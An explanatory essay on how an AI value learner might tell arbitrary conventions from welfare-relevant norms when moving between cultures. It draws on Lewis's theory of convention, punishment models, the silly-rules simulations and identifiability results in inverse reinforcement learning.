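# Telling arbitrary conventions from welfare-relevant norms when an AI system learns values across cultures

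## Why a rule observed in one culture may not belong in another

Societies have different rules about food, dress, greetings, property, privacy and much else. An AI system that learns how to behave by observing people picks up their rules, but it may later serve other people. Some of those rules protect health or safety almost anywhere while others are local habits, and the system will have seen people enforce both kinds.

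Developers train household robots partly on video that people film while doing chores. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a woman in Chennai who straps a smartphone to her head and slices mangoes for a little over two dollars an hour. Her footage goes to the data company Objectways, which has 90% of its customers in the United States, according to Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. A competitor, Micro1, collects more than 160,000 hours of such video a month from households in 71 countries. Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026) reports that a San Francisco robotics company is betting that humanoid robots can clean people's homes as a paid service. A Micro1 executive told Yang that the footage does not yet cover human interactions, so for now these robots are learning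 movements more than manners. But housework also involves manners, such as whose plate to fill first or which rooms a stranger may enter.

Workplaces have the same kind of rule. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new employee at a care home who has to find out where to walk without disturbing the residents, when anyone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written these rules down, so a care robot would have to learn them as the employee does, from what people do and what they object to.

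A *value learner* is an AI system that infers what people value from their behaviour, judgements or feedback. The AI researcher Nate Soares calls this task the value learning problem. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that researchers have studied parts of the problem in isolation but have not proposed a solution to the whole. One part is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would make observed behaviour sensible. The *source culture* is the population a system learned from, and the *deployment culture* is the population it operates in.

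A *norm* is a shared rule about what is acceptable in a group, upheld by approval and disapproval. Li and colleagues define it in terms a programmer can use, as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that others can observe. A *sanction* is any penalty for breaking a norm, from a cold look to exclusion or violence. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that people typically punish with silence, avoidance or withdrawn cooperation, so the offender often has to guess which rule they broke. Such sanctions reveal even less about why the group has the rule.

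Suppose that in every home in a robot's training footage, people leave their shoes at the door and scold children who forget. The robot can learn the rule and that people care about it. But it can't tell from the footage whether they are keeping street dirt off a floor where they sit and eat, honouring a shrine in the next room, or doing what their neighbours do.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine an AI system learning to make arrows by watching the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day on this work. The men smoke the shaft, point and feathers over a grill, keep the finished arrows warm in smoke, and use only dark feathers. Smoke may make the shaft harder and straighter, but smoking the feathers seems to do nothing for the arrow. A system that copied only the useful steps would make good arrows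 but break Awá norms. The one man who uses bright feathers and makes overlong arrows is mocked for it and does not socialise with the rest of the village.

### Convention and the side of the road

The standard philosophical account of rules that could have been different comes from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). It is arguably still the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis started from coordination problems, which are recurring situations where people benefit from fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. In the usual example, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right. The payoffs here are invented. The first number in each cell is driver A's and the second is driver B's.

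| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| **A keeps right** | −100, −100 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers approaching each other pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and collide otherwise. Suppose passing safely has a payoff of 1 and colliding has a payoff of −100. If a fraction *p* of oncoming drivers keeps left, the expected payoff is *p* − 100(1 − *p*) for keeping left and (1 − *p*) − 100*p* for keeping right, so left is better whenever *p* is above one half. A sensible driver therefore does what most others do, and has no other reason to prefer either side.

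Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, concerns a regularity R in how a population acts in some recurring situation. R is a convention if and only if five conditions hold and are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on:

1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow R.
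3. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Provided that all but at most one person follow R, everyone prefers that the last person follow it too.
5. There is an alternative, R′, incompatible with R, of which the same would be true: if all but at most one followed R′, everyone would prefer that the last person did.

British drivers meet all five conditions by keeping left, with keeping right as the alternative. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary.

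The table also shows that complying with a rule can matter even when its content doesn't. Drivers get 1 each whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, so the choice of side makes no difference. But once a rule is in force, a driver who breaks it goes from 1 to −100, a loss of 101, and harms someone else too. A value learner that marked the side of the road as arbitrary and concluded that it could ignore the local rule would kill people.

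Lewis's fifth condition does not require the alternative to be equally good. Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right and more than nine in ten Swedish drivers sat on the left side of the car, which gave them a poor view when overtaking. Keeping left passed Lewis's test even though it was probably the worse choice. Accidents fell after the switch, but people were also driving with unusual care, and by 1969 accident rates had returned to their earlier level, so any advantage of driving on the right was too small to show in those rates for long.

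For a value learner, it helps to define a *convention* more strictly, as a norm whose content could have been different without loss, provided everyone followed the alternative. A *welfare-relevant norm* is one whose content affects how well people fare, apart from the offence they take when someone breaks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example of the second kind from the economist Robert Sugden. Two academics swap houses every summer, and each must decide whether to look after the other's home. Suppose each gets a payoff of 2 if both take care and 0 if neither does. If only one takes care, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. The content of this rule matters, because replacing "take care of the house" with "leave it as you like" would lower each person's payoff from 2 to 0. The rule is also harder to sustain than a rule of the road, because a person who breaks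 it while the other complies gets 3 instead of 2.

People punish breaches of arbitrary conventions as well as breaches of norms that protect welfare. Lewis gave a reason to expect this. Once a convention is in place, anyone who breaks it acts against other people's preferences and apparently against their own, so others respond with reproach, distrust or punishment. Groups also enforce rules that solve no coordination problem, such as dress codes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule *silly* if following it gives no one else a direct material benefit, and they stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who keep them. A scolding is therefore good evidence that a norm exists, but it does little to show whether the norm is arbitrary or protects welfare.

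Asking people may not help much either. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members would wrongly deny that their words are conventional. For Burge, a practice is arbitrary if it arose by historical accident and if people could, with similar effort, have learned an incompatible one that served roughly the same purpose. Whether a practice meets these conditions depends on its history and on alternatives that nobody in the society may ever have seen. Arbitrariness may also be a matter of degree. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor measures it by how likely a given outcome was to emerge, and concludes that almost everything is at least slightly conventional. On that view, a value learner should estimate how arbitrary a norm is, because a yes-or-no label loses information.

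### Why societies end up with different rules

Some differences between societies are arbitrary choices among equally good options. Some groups shake hands on meeting, some bow and some kiss on the cheek. Any of these works as a greeting, though a group has to settle on one.

People who share a goal may also need different rules if they live under different conditions. In places where tap water carries disease, a rule to boil it protects everyone in the house, but people who care just as much about their health don't need the rule if a utility treats their water. Filmed chores show smaller differences of this kind. The founder of Objectways told Yang that kitchens and brooms in India are very different from American ones, so a way of sweeping that works well in one country may be clumsy in the other, even though people in both want a clean floor.

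Rules can also differ between cultures because people hold different beliefs about facts. The Awá associate bright feathers with the world of spirits and ancestors, and only women handle them, to make headbands and bracelets that men wear in religious rituals. Someone who believes in this association has a reason not to put bright feathers on a hunting arrow. An outsider who does use them may respect the dead just as much but not share the belief.

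Finally, societies can hold the same values but weigh them differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) models this formally, with a shared account of how far behaviour serves each value and clusters of people who have similar preferences among the values. Suppose a care robot notices that a resident has stopped taking her tablets, and she has asked it not to tell her daughter. Suppose also that telling the daughter scores 0.9 for health and 0.2 for privacy, while silence scores 0.3 and 0.9. A community that gives health a weight of 0.7 and privacy 0.3 rates telling at 0.69 and silence at 0.48. A community with the reverse weights rates telling at 0.41 and silence at 0.72, so the two arrive at opposite rules even though they agree on every score. *RobotValues* (2026) tests household robots on decisions in which human values conflict. People within a society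 also disagree in this way, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* warns that assigning one value system to a whole society can misrepresent its members, which is why "the deployment culture" is also a simplification.

A single rule can have more than one of these explanations. Families may have begun leaving shoes at the door because the street was filthy, come to see it as respect for the home, and kept it up after the street was paved.

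### Keep the rule, keep its purpose, or drop it

A value learner that moves to a new culture has three options for each norm it has observed. In the shoe example, suppose the robot moves to a country where people wear shoes indoors. It can keep the rule and ask every visitor to take their shoes off. It can keep the rule's purpose but work out a new rule that suits local conditions, such as mopping the hall each evening. Or it can drop the rule and follow the local one.

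Which option is right depends largely on why the norm exists. The system should replace an arbitrary greeting with the local one. If a rule protects health under certain conditions, the system should keep it where those conditions hold and still serve its purpose elsewhere. Cases where cultures hold different beliefs or weigh considerations differently are harder, because the system has to decide whose beliefs or weights to act on.

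Keeping the purpose of a rule demands the most understanding, since the system must know that people value one thing for the sake of another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats these means-and-ends relations as a way to address what it calls the value generalization problem, the difficulty of predicting values a system has never seen expressed from the few that it has. If a robot knows that the family removes its shoes to keep the floor clean, it can predict that they will object to a muddy dog in the house. If it guesses the wrong purpose, it will make mistakes that no one in either culture would make.

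Following the local rule is easier when somebody states it. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, reversed the house rules in 11 test episodes to see whether models were attending to the rules or falling back on custom. It found evidence that models can adjust to rules given to them explicitly, but the care-home employee is not given a list of rules.

A system that learns rules in one culture and is deployed in another can make two errors. It can impose a foreign custom by keeping a rule that did nothing for welfare in the first culture or does nothing for it in the second, or it can discard a protection by dropping a rule that kept people from harm. Making one error rarer tends to make the other more common. Let *p* be the probability that a rule protects people in the deployment culture, *D* the harm from wrongly dropping it and *I* the harm from wrongly keeping it. If the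 system must either keep or drop the rule, keeping it is better when *p* is greater than *I*/(*I* + *D*). If *D* is twenty times *I*, a 5% chance that the rule protects someone is enough to keep it. Keeping every rule as a precaution can still be a mistake, because *I* is sometimes enormous, as when a car keeps left in France and drives into oncoming traffic.

These costs depend on what counts as welfare, and people disagree about that. If only material effects on others count, bright feathers on an arrow harm nobody, but someone who believes in the spirits and ancestors might see a real injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* recounts a similar argument among psychologists over the definition of morality. Elliot Turiel defined moral transgressions by harm, injustice or the violation of rights, and his critics objected that this "does not travel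 well", because people in non-Western cultures treat many more acts as moral matters. Designers who settle on one definition of welfare for a value learner have already taken a side, and people also disagree about who should make that choice.

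## Models of why groups enforce rules that help no one directly

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, argued that punishment can sustain any behavior, whether or not it benefits the group. If they are right, a value learner can't infer that a rule does good because a group takes the trouble to enforce it, or that it does more good than other rules because its penalties are harsher.

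### How punishment can hold almost any behaviour in place

Suppose the people of a village cooperate to clear a shared irrigation ditch every spring. Someone who stays at home avoids the work and still gets the water. If the others punish shirkers heavily enough, shirkers end up worse off than those who help. But punishing takes time and causes quarrels, so a villager who clears the ditch and leaves the punishing to others does better than one who does both. If people copy whoever is doing best, they eventually stop punishing shirkers, and then they stop clearing the ditch.

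One solution is to punish anyone who fails to punish a shirker, anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on without end. If everyone else in the village does this, no villager can gain by skipping the work or the punishing.

The same reasoning holds even if the ditch carries no water, as a model in Henrich and Boyd's *Why People Punish Defectors* (2001) shows. Following the rule lowers a person's payoff by *C*, and each punisher lowers a rule-breaker's payoff by *ρ*. If *n* people punish and nobody makes mistakes, people do better by following the rule whenever *nρ* is greater than *C*. The rule's benefit to the group doesn't affect this comparison, because everyone shares it, including rule-breakers. With 20 punishers who each take away 3, people will follow any rule that lowers their payoff by less than 60, whether the rule is to clear the ditch or to wear a hat while clearing it.

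Punishment has to outweigh *C*, so a group needs harsh penalties where people are strongly tempted to break a rule. A heavy penalty is therefore evidence of strong temptation, but not evidence that the rule benefits anyone.

Henrich and Boyd doubted that people really punish those who fail to punish those who fail to punish, and thought that the endless chain "seems like a mathematical trick". Their own solution needs only a few levels of punishment and a slight tendency to copy the majority. When nearly everyone follows a rule, people rarely need to punish rule-breakers. They need to punish non-punishers even less often, because someone must first break the rule and someone else must let it pass. The gain from not punishing therefore shrinks at each level, until even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs it.

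Suppose a group has 20 members, people make mistakes 1% of the time, and punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by a third as much as it lowers the target's. People will keep punishing rule-breakers if they give a weight of about 0.3% to copying the majority and the other 99.7% to copying the successful. A weight of about 0.07% on copying the majority is enough to keep them punishing people who fail to punish. Without punishment, that weight would have to exceed 50% to keep people following a rule that lowers their own payoff. Once the highest level of punishment is stable, it makes the level below worth keeping up, and so on down to the rule itself.

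The model has another stable outcome, in which nobody follows the rule and nobody punishes, so similar groups can end up with different rules. Henrich and Boyd expect useful rules to spread, since prosperous groups may grow faster, win more wars and attract imitators. The rules that groups enforce would then be somewhat better than a random selection. But a useless rule that is easy to follow barely changes how prosperous a group is, so competition between groups would be slow to remove it.

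How much a value learner should update when it sees a norm enforced depends on how often groups enforce conventions. Suppose, for illustration, that groups punish breaches of 90% of their welfare-relevant norms and 80% of their conventions. If a system gives a norm a 50% chance of being welfare-relevant and then sees someone punish a breach of it, the system should raise that probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If groups punished breaches of only 10% of their conventions, the same observation would raise it to 90%.

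### What people learn from watching silly rules

Stable punishment explains how useless rules can last, but not why societies have so many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that silly rules help people judge whether their neighbours will enforce the rules that matter.

In their model, each interaction brings together two members of a group and a potential rule-breaker from outside it, the scofflaw. Chance makes one member the victim and the other the bystander. Some members are punishers, who always act against a violation, and the rest never do. Punishers pay a small cost *c* in each interaction to signal what they are. The scofflaw obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. An important rule affects the victim and a silly rule doesn't, so the victim's payoffs, leaving *c* aside, are:

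| | Bystander is a punisher | Bystander is not a punisher |
|---|---|---|
| **Important rule** | +*R* | −*R* |
| **Silly rule** | 0 | 0 |

Bystanders never punish anyone in this model, because scofflaws break a rule only when the bystander won't punish them. A value learner that counted punishments would find none, even in a group that enforces its rules very well.

Members know the rules and the payoffs but not *θ*, the share of the group who are punishers. A member can leave at any time for a safe payoff of 0. An important interaction gives the victim an average payoff of (2*θ* − 1)*R*, so if signalling doesn't reduce payoffs, staying is better than leaving only when more than half the group are punishers. People who leave see no more interactions, so they never get a reason to come back.

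Every interaction shows members whether one more bystander is a punisher, and a silly interaction shows it with nothing at stake. The model's *density*, *d*, is the share of interactions that fall under silly rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to add silly interactions without making the important ones rarer or less valuable. Agents discount future payoffs by a factor *γ* for each interaction they have to wait, so extra interactions would shrink the value of the important ones. To prevent this, the model replaces *γ* with

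*γ*<sub>*d*</sub> = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.9 and no silly rules, the stream of important interactions is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 times the value of one. With *d* = 0.9, only one interaction in ten is important, but the discount factor rises to 0.99, so the stream is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99), which is again 10. A member of the group with silly rules therefore sees ten bystanders in the time a member of the other group sees one, while running the same risk.

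If signalling doesn't reduce members' payoffs, more silly rules are always better. The proof uses a member who watches 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions and then decides permanently whether to stay. The member watches ten interactions at *d* = 0.99, of which on average 0.1 are important, and a hundred at *d* = 0.9999, of which on average 0.01 are important. As *d* approaches 1, the member learns almost exactly how reliable enforcement is while risking almost nothing.

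### When silly rules help a group and when they break it

Signalling has a cost in real life, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents in three situations, under a range of costs and densities, with *R* set to 1. The agents start with beliefs as if they had already met a certain number of punishers and non-punishers.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Initial tally | Effect of more silly rules |
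|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60% | 30 to 20 | More groups shrink or collapse as *c* rises |
| False alarm | 60% | 1.2 to 0.8 | More groups survive, if *c* is low |
| Real breakdown | 40% | 1.2 to 0.8 | Groups break up sooner, if *c* is low |

In the settled group, members already know that enforcement is good, so silly rules only add effort. With 60% punishers, an important interaction is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the victim. At a density of 0.9 there are ten interactions for every important one, so if *c* is 0.02, signalling takes away at least as much value as the protection provides. At that value of *c*, the densest groups collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest silly rules kept their size throughout.

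The false alarm doesn't change enforcement, but it makes members less sure of it. Both tallies imply 60% punishers, but a single encounter with a non-punisher lowers the estimate to 59% in the settled group and to 40% in the alarmed one. In a group with few silly rules, a worried member can learn more only by risking real losses, and many leave. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, nine in ten observations carry no such risk. About 75% of these groups survived for 250 timesteps, with an average of 50 members. Each timestep contains, on average, one important interaction per agent. Surviving groups with a lower density of silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised.

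When enforcement really had broken down, most groups with many rules that help no one directly emptied within a few timesteps, while groups with few such rules took much longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as a benefit too, because members could expect to lose by staying.

Their real-world example is the Awá, whose rules about arrows cover much more than feathers and smoke. Each man's arrows match his height, at 1.4 to 1.7 metres, and his people bury them with him. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows but used only nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. If the model is right, all these arrows, including one man's overlong ones, give people daily chances to see who keeps the rules and who objects when someone breaks them, without putting anyone's food or safety at risk.

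The Awá example illustrates the model without testing it, since nobody in this account measured whether strictness about arrows goes with better enforcement of rules about sharing or violence. It also fits the simulations awkwardly, because silly rules helped simulated groups only when the rules imposed little burden, and arrow-making takes up much of an Awá man's day. He would spend some of that time making arrows under any rules, though.

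### Practice at enforcing

Silly rules might also help by giving people practice, as Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hypothesize in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) and its journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their agents are neural networks that start with no concept of a rule or a punishment and learn by trial and error from the pixels around them.

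Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, gather berries in a small two-dimensional world. The berries come in 24 colours, and each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison acts only after 100 time steps, when it cuts the value of later berries to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and can't easily tell which one poisoned it.

Agents can also fire a beam at each other. Normally, the shooter loses 20 points for a hit and the target loses 35. But when an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it change colour, though it doesn't see the change itself, and whoever hits it gains 15 points. Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. They trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of rules.

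Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. They did learn under either set of rules, because a hit from the beam follows the offence much sooner than the poison's effects do. Populations with either set of rules also ended up with more total points than those without rules, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment.

Adding the harmless taboo raised the group's total reward further in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The results for the fourth and fifth held up after correcting for ten comparisons. The gain in total reward was temporary, but the populations with the harmless taboo remained better at avoiding poison.

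The order in which the agents learned explains the advantage. They first stopped shooting at innocent agents, then became good at hitting offenders, and then learned to leave taboo berries alone. A second taboo produced more offenders early on, so agents got more practice at hitting them. Later, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

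To check what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues switched off learning and put each one in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents from the two-taboo populations were more inclined to avoid the poisonous berry and to punish the offender.

In the preprint, Köster and colleagues also varied the number of players, the number of berry types and how long the poison took to act. The harmless taboo tended to help more when the world was more crowded and the poison was harder to identify. The trend was uneven, though, and among the group sizes they tested, the taboo helped most with eight players, the number in the main experiment.

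The agents cannot tell the two taboos apart unless they have worked out how the poison acts. With each hit, the offender loses 35 points and the punisher gains 15, whichever taboo was broken. A value learner watching a trained population would see agents avoid both berries and punish anyone who ate either, but it could not tell from the punishments which berry was poisonous.

### Arbitrary rules that a group may still need

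If these models are right, a group can benefit from having a rule even when its content is arbitrary. The Awá could presumably have settled on bright feathers for arrows and dark ones for headbands, and had just as many chances to watch each other. Such a rule is still a convention, because the group would lose nothing by switching to one that is equally easy to follow, though it might be worse off with no such rules at all.

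For a system in a new culture, this is a reason to follow the local silly rules and leave the source culture's behind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what happens to a human group when many artificial agents join it and ignore its silly rules, as driverless cars might on a highway. Their model suggests that people might leave the group, even if the machines would have acted against a serious offence. Suppose 60% of the people are punishers, and half of all bystanders are machines that never react when a silly rule is broken. If people count the machines like anyone else, they will see only 30% of bystanders react, below the 50% at which membership is worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also raise the opposite worry, that robots which learn and enforce silly rules could make them more rigid and change what they mean.

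Important rules are still more valuable than silly ones. When a system can't comply with every rule, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would have it compromise on the silly ones first, whereas a system that treats every enforced rule alike will compromise on all of them equally. They also expect important rules to vary between places only for a reason, and silly ones to vary even without one. A system could check this only by looking at more than one culture.

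### What the models assume about real groups

Both models depend on bystanders who punish on behalf of others, and some anthropologists have argued that such people are rare in small societies. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues examined ethnographic texts on 60 largely non-industrial societies. They counted as punishment any penalty that people impose for an offence, including ridicule and exclusion. By their estimate, third-party punishment was present in about 94% of the societies and retaliation by victims in about 67%. Third-party punishment did not require courts or police. Among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, for example, whole camps ridiculed and ostracised offenders.

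Bystanders do step in to punish, but sometimes only on behalf of certain people. Garfield and colleagues found punishment on behalf of relatives in about 39% of societies, more often where kinship organises social life. If a man steps in only for his cousins, a stranger who watches him learns little about whether he would step in for her. Their data also cover only who punishes and for whom, not whether arbitrary rules improve the enforcement of important ones.

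The benefit of silly rules depends on the stronger assumption that people who enforce one rule will enforce the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this in by having each member punish either every violation or none. Köster and colleagues do so by using the same beam and the same reward for both taboos. In real life, a neighbour who complains about an unmown lawn may not confront a burglar. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* investigates the related question of whether people who watch others punish some violations pick up general habits of enforcement and apply them to new ones. Even if they do, they might enforce only the rules that are easy and safe to enforce.

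Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the idea of signalling from Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010). In that paper, *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, punishers signal to each other and act only when enough of them are willing, but in the silly-rules model a single punisher always acts. If real bystanders wait for support, the number who object together may be more informative than whether any one of them objects.

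The berry experiment also does not address the problem that Boyd and Richerson set out to solve. Its agents punish because the designers give them 15 points for it, and the designers choose the taboos. Köster and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that higher payoffs in a simulation do not show that silly rules evolved in human societies because they raised payoffs.

Other explanations of silly rules don't assume that enforcing them has any benefit. People may use the rules as an easy way to show they belong to the group. They may also keep every rule they inherit because they can't tell which ones matter. Köster and colleagues give the example of Latin American cooks who add ash to their maize because it is traditional, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler account, in which familiar behaviour makes people feel good and they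 react in unfriendly ways to unfamiliar behaviour because seeing it makes them uncomfortable. On that account, people would react badly to both an unusual arrow and an unusual way of cooking maize.

Under all of these explanations, people can sincerely enforce useless rules, so the case against inferring that a rule benefits people from the fact that they enforce it does not depend on which explanation is right. The explanations differ on what happens if a newcomer ignores a silly rule. If enforcement comes from discomfort with the unfamiliar, the only harm may be that people take offence, which could fade as they get used to the newcomer. If Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are right, people would also become less sure that their neighbours will protect them.

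## What comparing several cultures can and cannot reveal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that only silly rules vary between places without a reason. They warn that a system that ignored this would be too confident that a new country will have a familiar dress code, and not confident enough that it will have rules against speeding. They argue for the prediction without testing it, but a value learner can reason backwards from it to classify a rule. A rule found mainly where some condition makes it useful is probably a response to that condition, while one found here and there with no pattern is probably a convention.

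To find out why people take off their shoes at the door, a learner could compare towns with dirty streets and towns with clean ones. It could study how individuals behave in each town, or record only which towns have the rule. Studying individuals takes far more data, but researchers have worked out in detail when it succeeds.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning models a person making a series of choices. The person's current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities are the *dynamics* of the environment. A reward function specifies how much the person values each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function and works out how to act. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward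 function that would explain someone's actions, assuming that those actions serve the person's goals.

The method can work on a very large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

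Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tidy family on a filthy street decides each day whether to take their shoes off indoors. The floor is clean the next day only if they do. They value a clean floor at 5 and the bother of taking off their shoes at −1, and their discount factor is 0.9. Taking their shoes off is therefore better by 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. Most models allow for some randomness in people's choices, and under the usual formula this family takes their shoes off 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−3.5</sup>), or 97%, of the time.

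The respectful family next door doesn't mind a dirty floor but values taking off their shoes at 3.5, as a mark of respect for the home. They also take their shoes off 97% of the time, so a learner couldn't work out which family is which from any amount of footage of this street.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how large this ambiguity is. Let *π*(*a*|*s*) be the probability that a person takes action *a* in state *s*, *T*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) the probability that this leads to state *s′*, *γ* the discount factor and *λ* the amount of randomness in the person's choices. Now choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state. The reward function

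*r*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* Σ *T*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*)

explains the behaviour perfectly, where the sum runs over all the states that might come next and *v*(*s*) is the total value the person expects from state *s* onwards. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function contains *nk* numbers. Behaviour supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) of them, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so *n* numbers remain free. In effect, the learner can't tell how far people act for the sake of the action and how far for what comes after it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this is a fact about the model, so a better method of estimation would not help.

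### What a second environment adds

Suppose the council paves the street, so shoes no longer dirty the floor. Taking shoes off is now only a bother for the tidy family, so they do it 27% of the time, while the respectful family still do it 97% of the time. The learner can now work out the tidy family's reward. Let *c* be the value to them of taking off their shoes, apart from any effect on the floor, and *g* the value of a clean floor. Their behaviour shows that *c* + 0.9*g* = 3.5 on the filthy street and *c* = −1 on the paved street, so *g* must be 5.

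Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the two environments differ enough. At most one reward function then explains the behaviour in both, apart from a constant that can be added everywhere without changing any choice. Two people with different discount factors can replace the two environments. A family with the tidy family's reward but a discount factor of 0.5 would gain 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 from taking their shoes off on the filthy street, and would do so 82% of the time. Comparing the two families again gives *c* = −1 and *g* = 5, if the learner knows each family's discount factor.

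Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, devised a test that a program can run to check whether two environments differ enough for a learner to recover the reward, up to a constant. The dynamics supply a set of linear equations for the values *v*(*s*) in both environments, which are 2*n* unknowns in all. The learner can recover the reward if and only if 2*n* − 1 of these equations are independent. Fairly small differences can be enough. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, the learner needed to watch only one agent that slipped to a random neighbouring square 20% of the time and another that slipped 40% of the time.

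A learner that could design its own environments would need very few of them to learn an agent's preferences. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of a maze in which an agent always walks to one square. Nobody can tell whether the agent also likes another square on the way until the experimenter moves the walls. An experimenter with complete freedom could find the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs, then place every other state on a scale between them by offering gambles. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required, so about 30 would be enough to place 1,000 states to within a thousandth of the scale. Amin and Singh call such freedom unrealistic, and it certainly is for cultures, since nobody can give a society a new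 disease to see whether its rules change.

A learner may still be able to choose which existing environments to watch. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks the environment likely to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In a set of 100 random mazes, one version learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did from 100. It often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. An agent in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the empty squares. For the shoe rule, a similar test might be a house with an earth floor, which is never clean. If people still leave their shoes at the door, they must have a reason other than keeping the floor clean.

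More demonstrations can't make up for a missing kind of environment. Villin and colleagues prove that a learner's error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, and the other comes from aspects of the reward that made no difference in any environment the learner observed. A learner that has only observed homes on filthy streets will be just as unsure about homes on paved streets after ten million examples as after ten thousand.

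Environments that are nearly alike are also hard to learn from. Suppose the tidy family move to a street where shoes dirty the floor 99% of the time instead of always. They would now take their shoes off 96.9% of the time. If the learner measures 96.8%, it will conclude that a clean floor is worth about 10 to them instead of 5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of the angle between two environments' dynamics. The larger the angle, the better the learned reward carries over to a third environment.

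Rolland and colleagues prove that a learner can't fully recover the reward, however many environments it sees, if those environments include something that changes independently of people's actions and of everything else, such as the weather. Someone who hates rain and someone who loves it may behave identically in every climate, because neither can change the weather. The learner may still predict behaviour. In a simulation with shifting winds, it never recovered the reward, but after watching four agents under different winds it could work out the best behaviour under any other wind. Similarly, a value learner might correctly predict what people do in a drought without knowing how much they suffer from it.

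Designers can reduce the ambiguity by listing in advance the features that people might care about. In a 400-state model of company investment, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward from behaviour alone, but they recovered it exactly once they supplied the three features it depended on. This works only if the list is complete. A learner whose list includes floors but not shrines will attribute all shoe removal to concern for the floor, even where people take off their shoes out of respect for a shrine.

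### Separating a reward from local conditions

On the filthy street, a learner could describe the tidy family with a simple reward of 3.5 for taking off shoes. This number includes the value of tomorrow's clean floor, so it is wrong once the street is paved. A robot that still used it would keep asking visitors to take off their shoes, with no benefit to the family.

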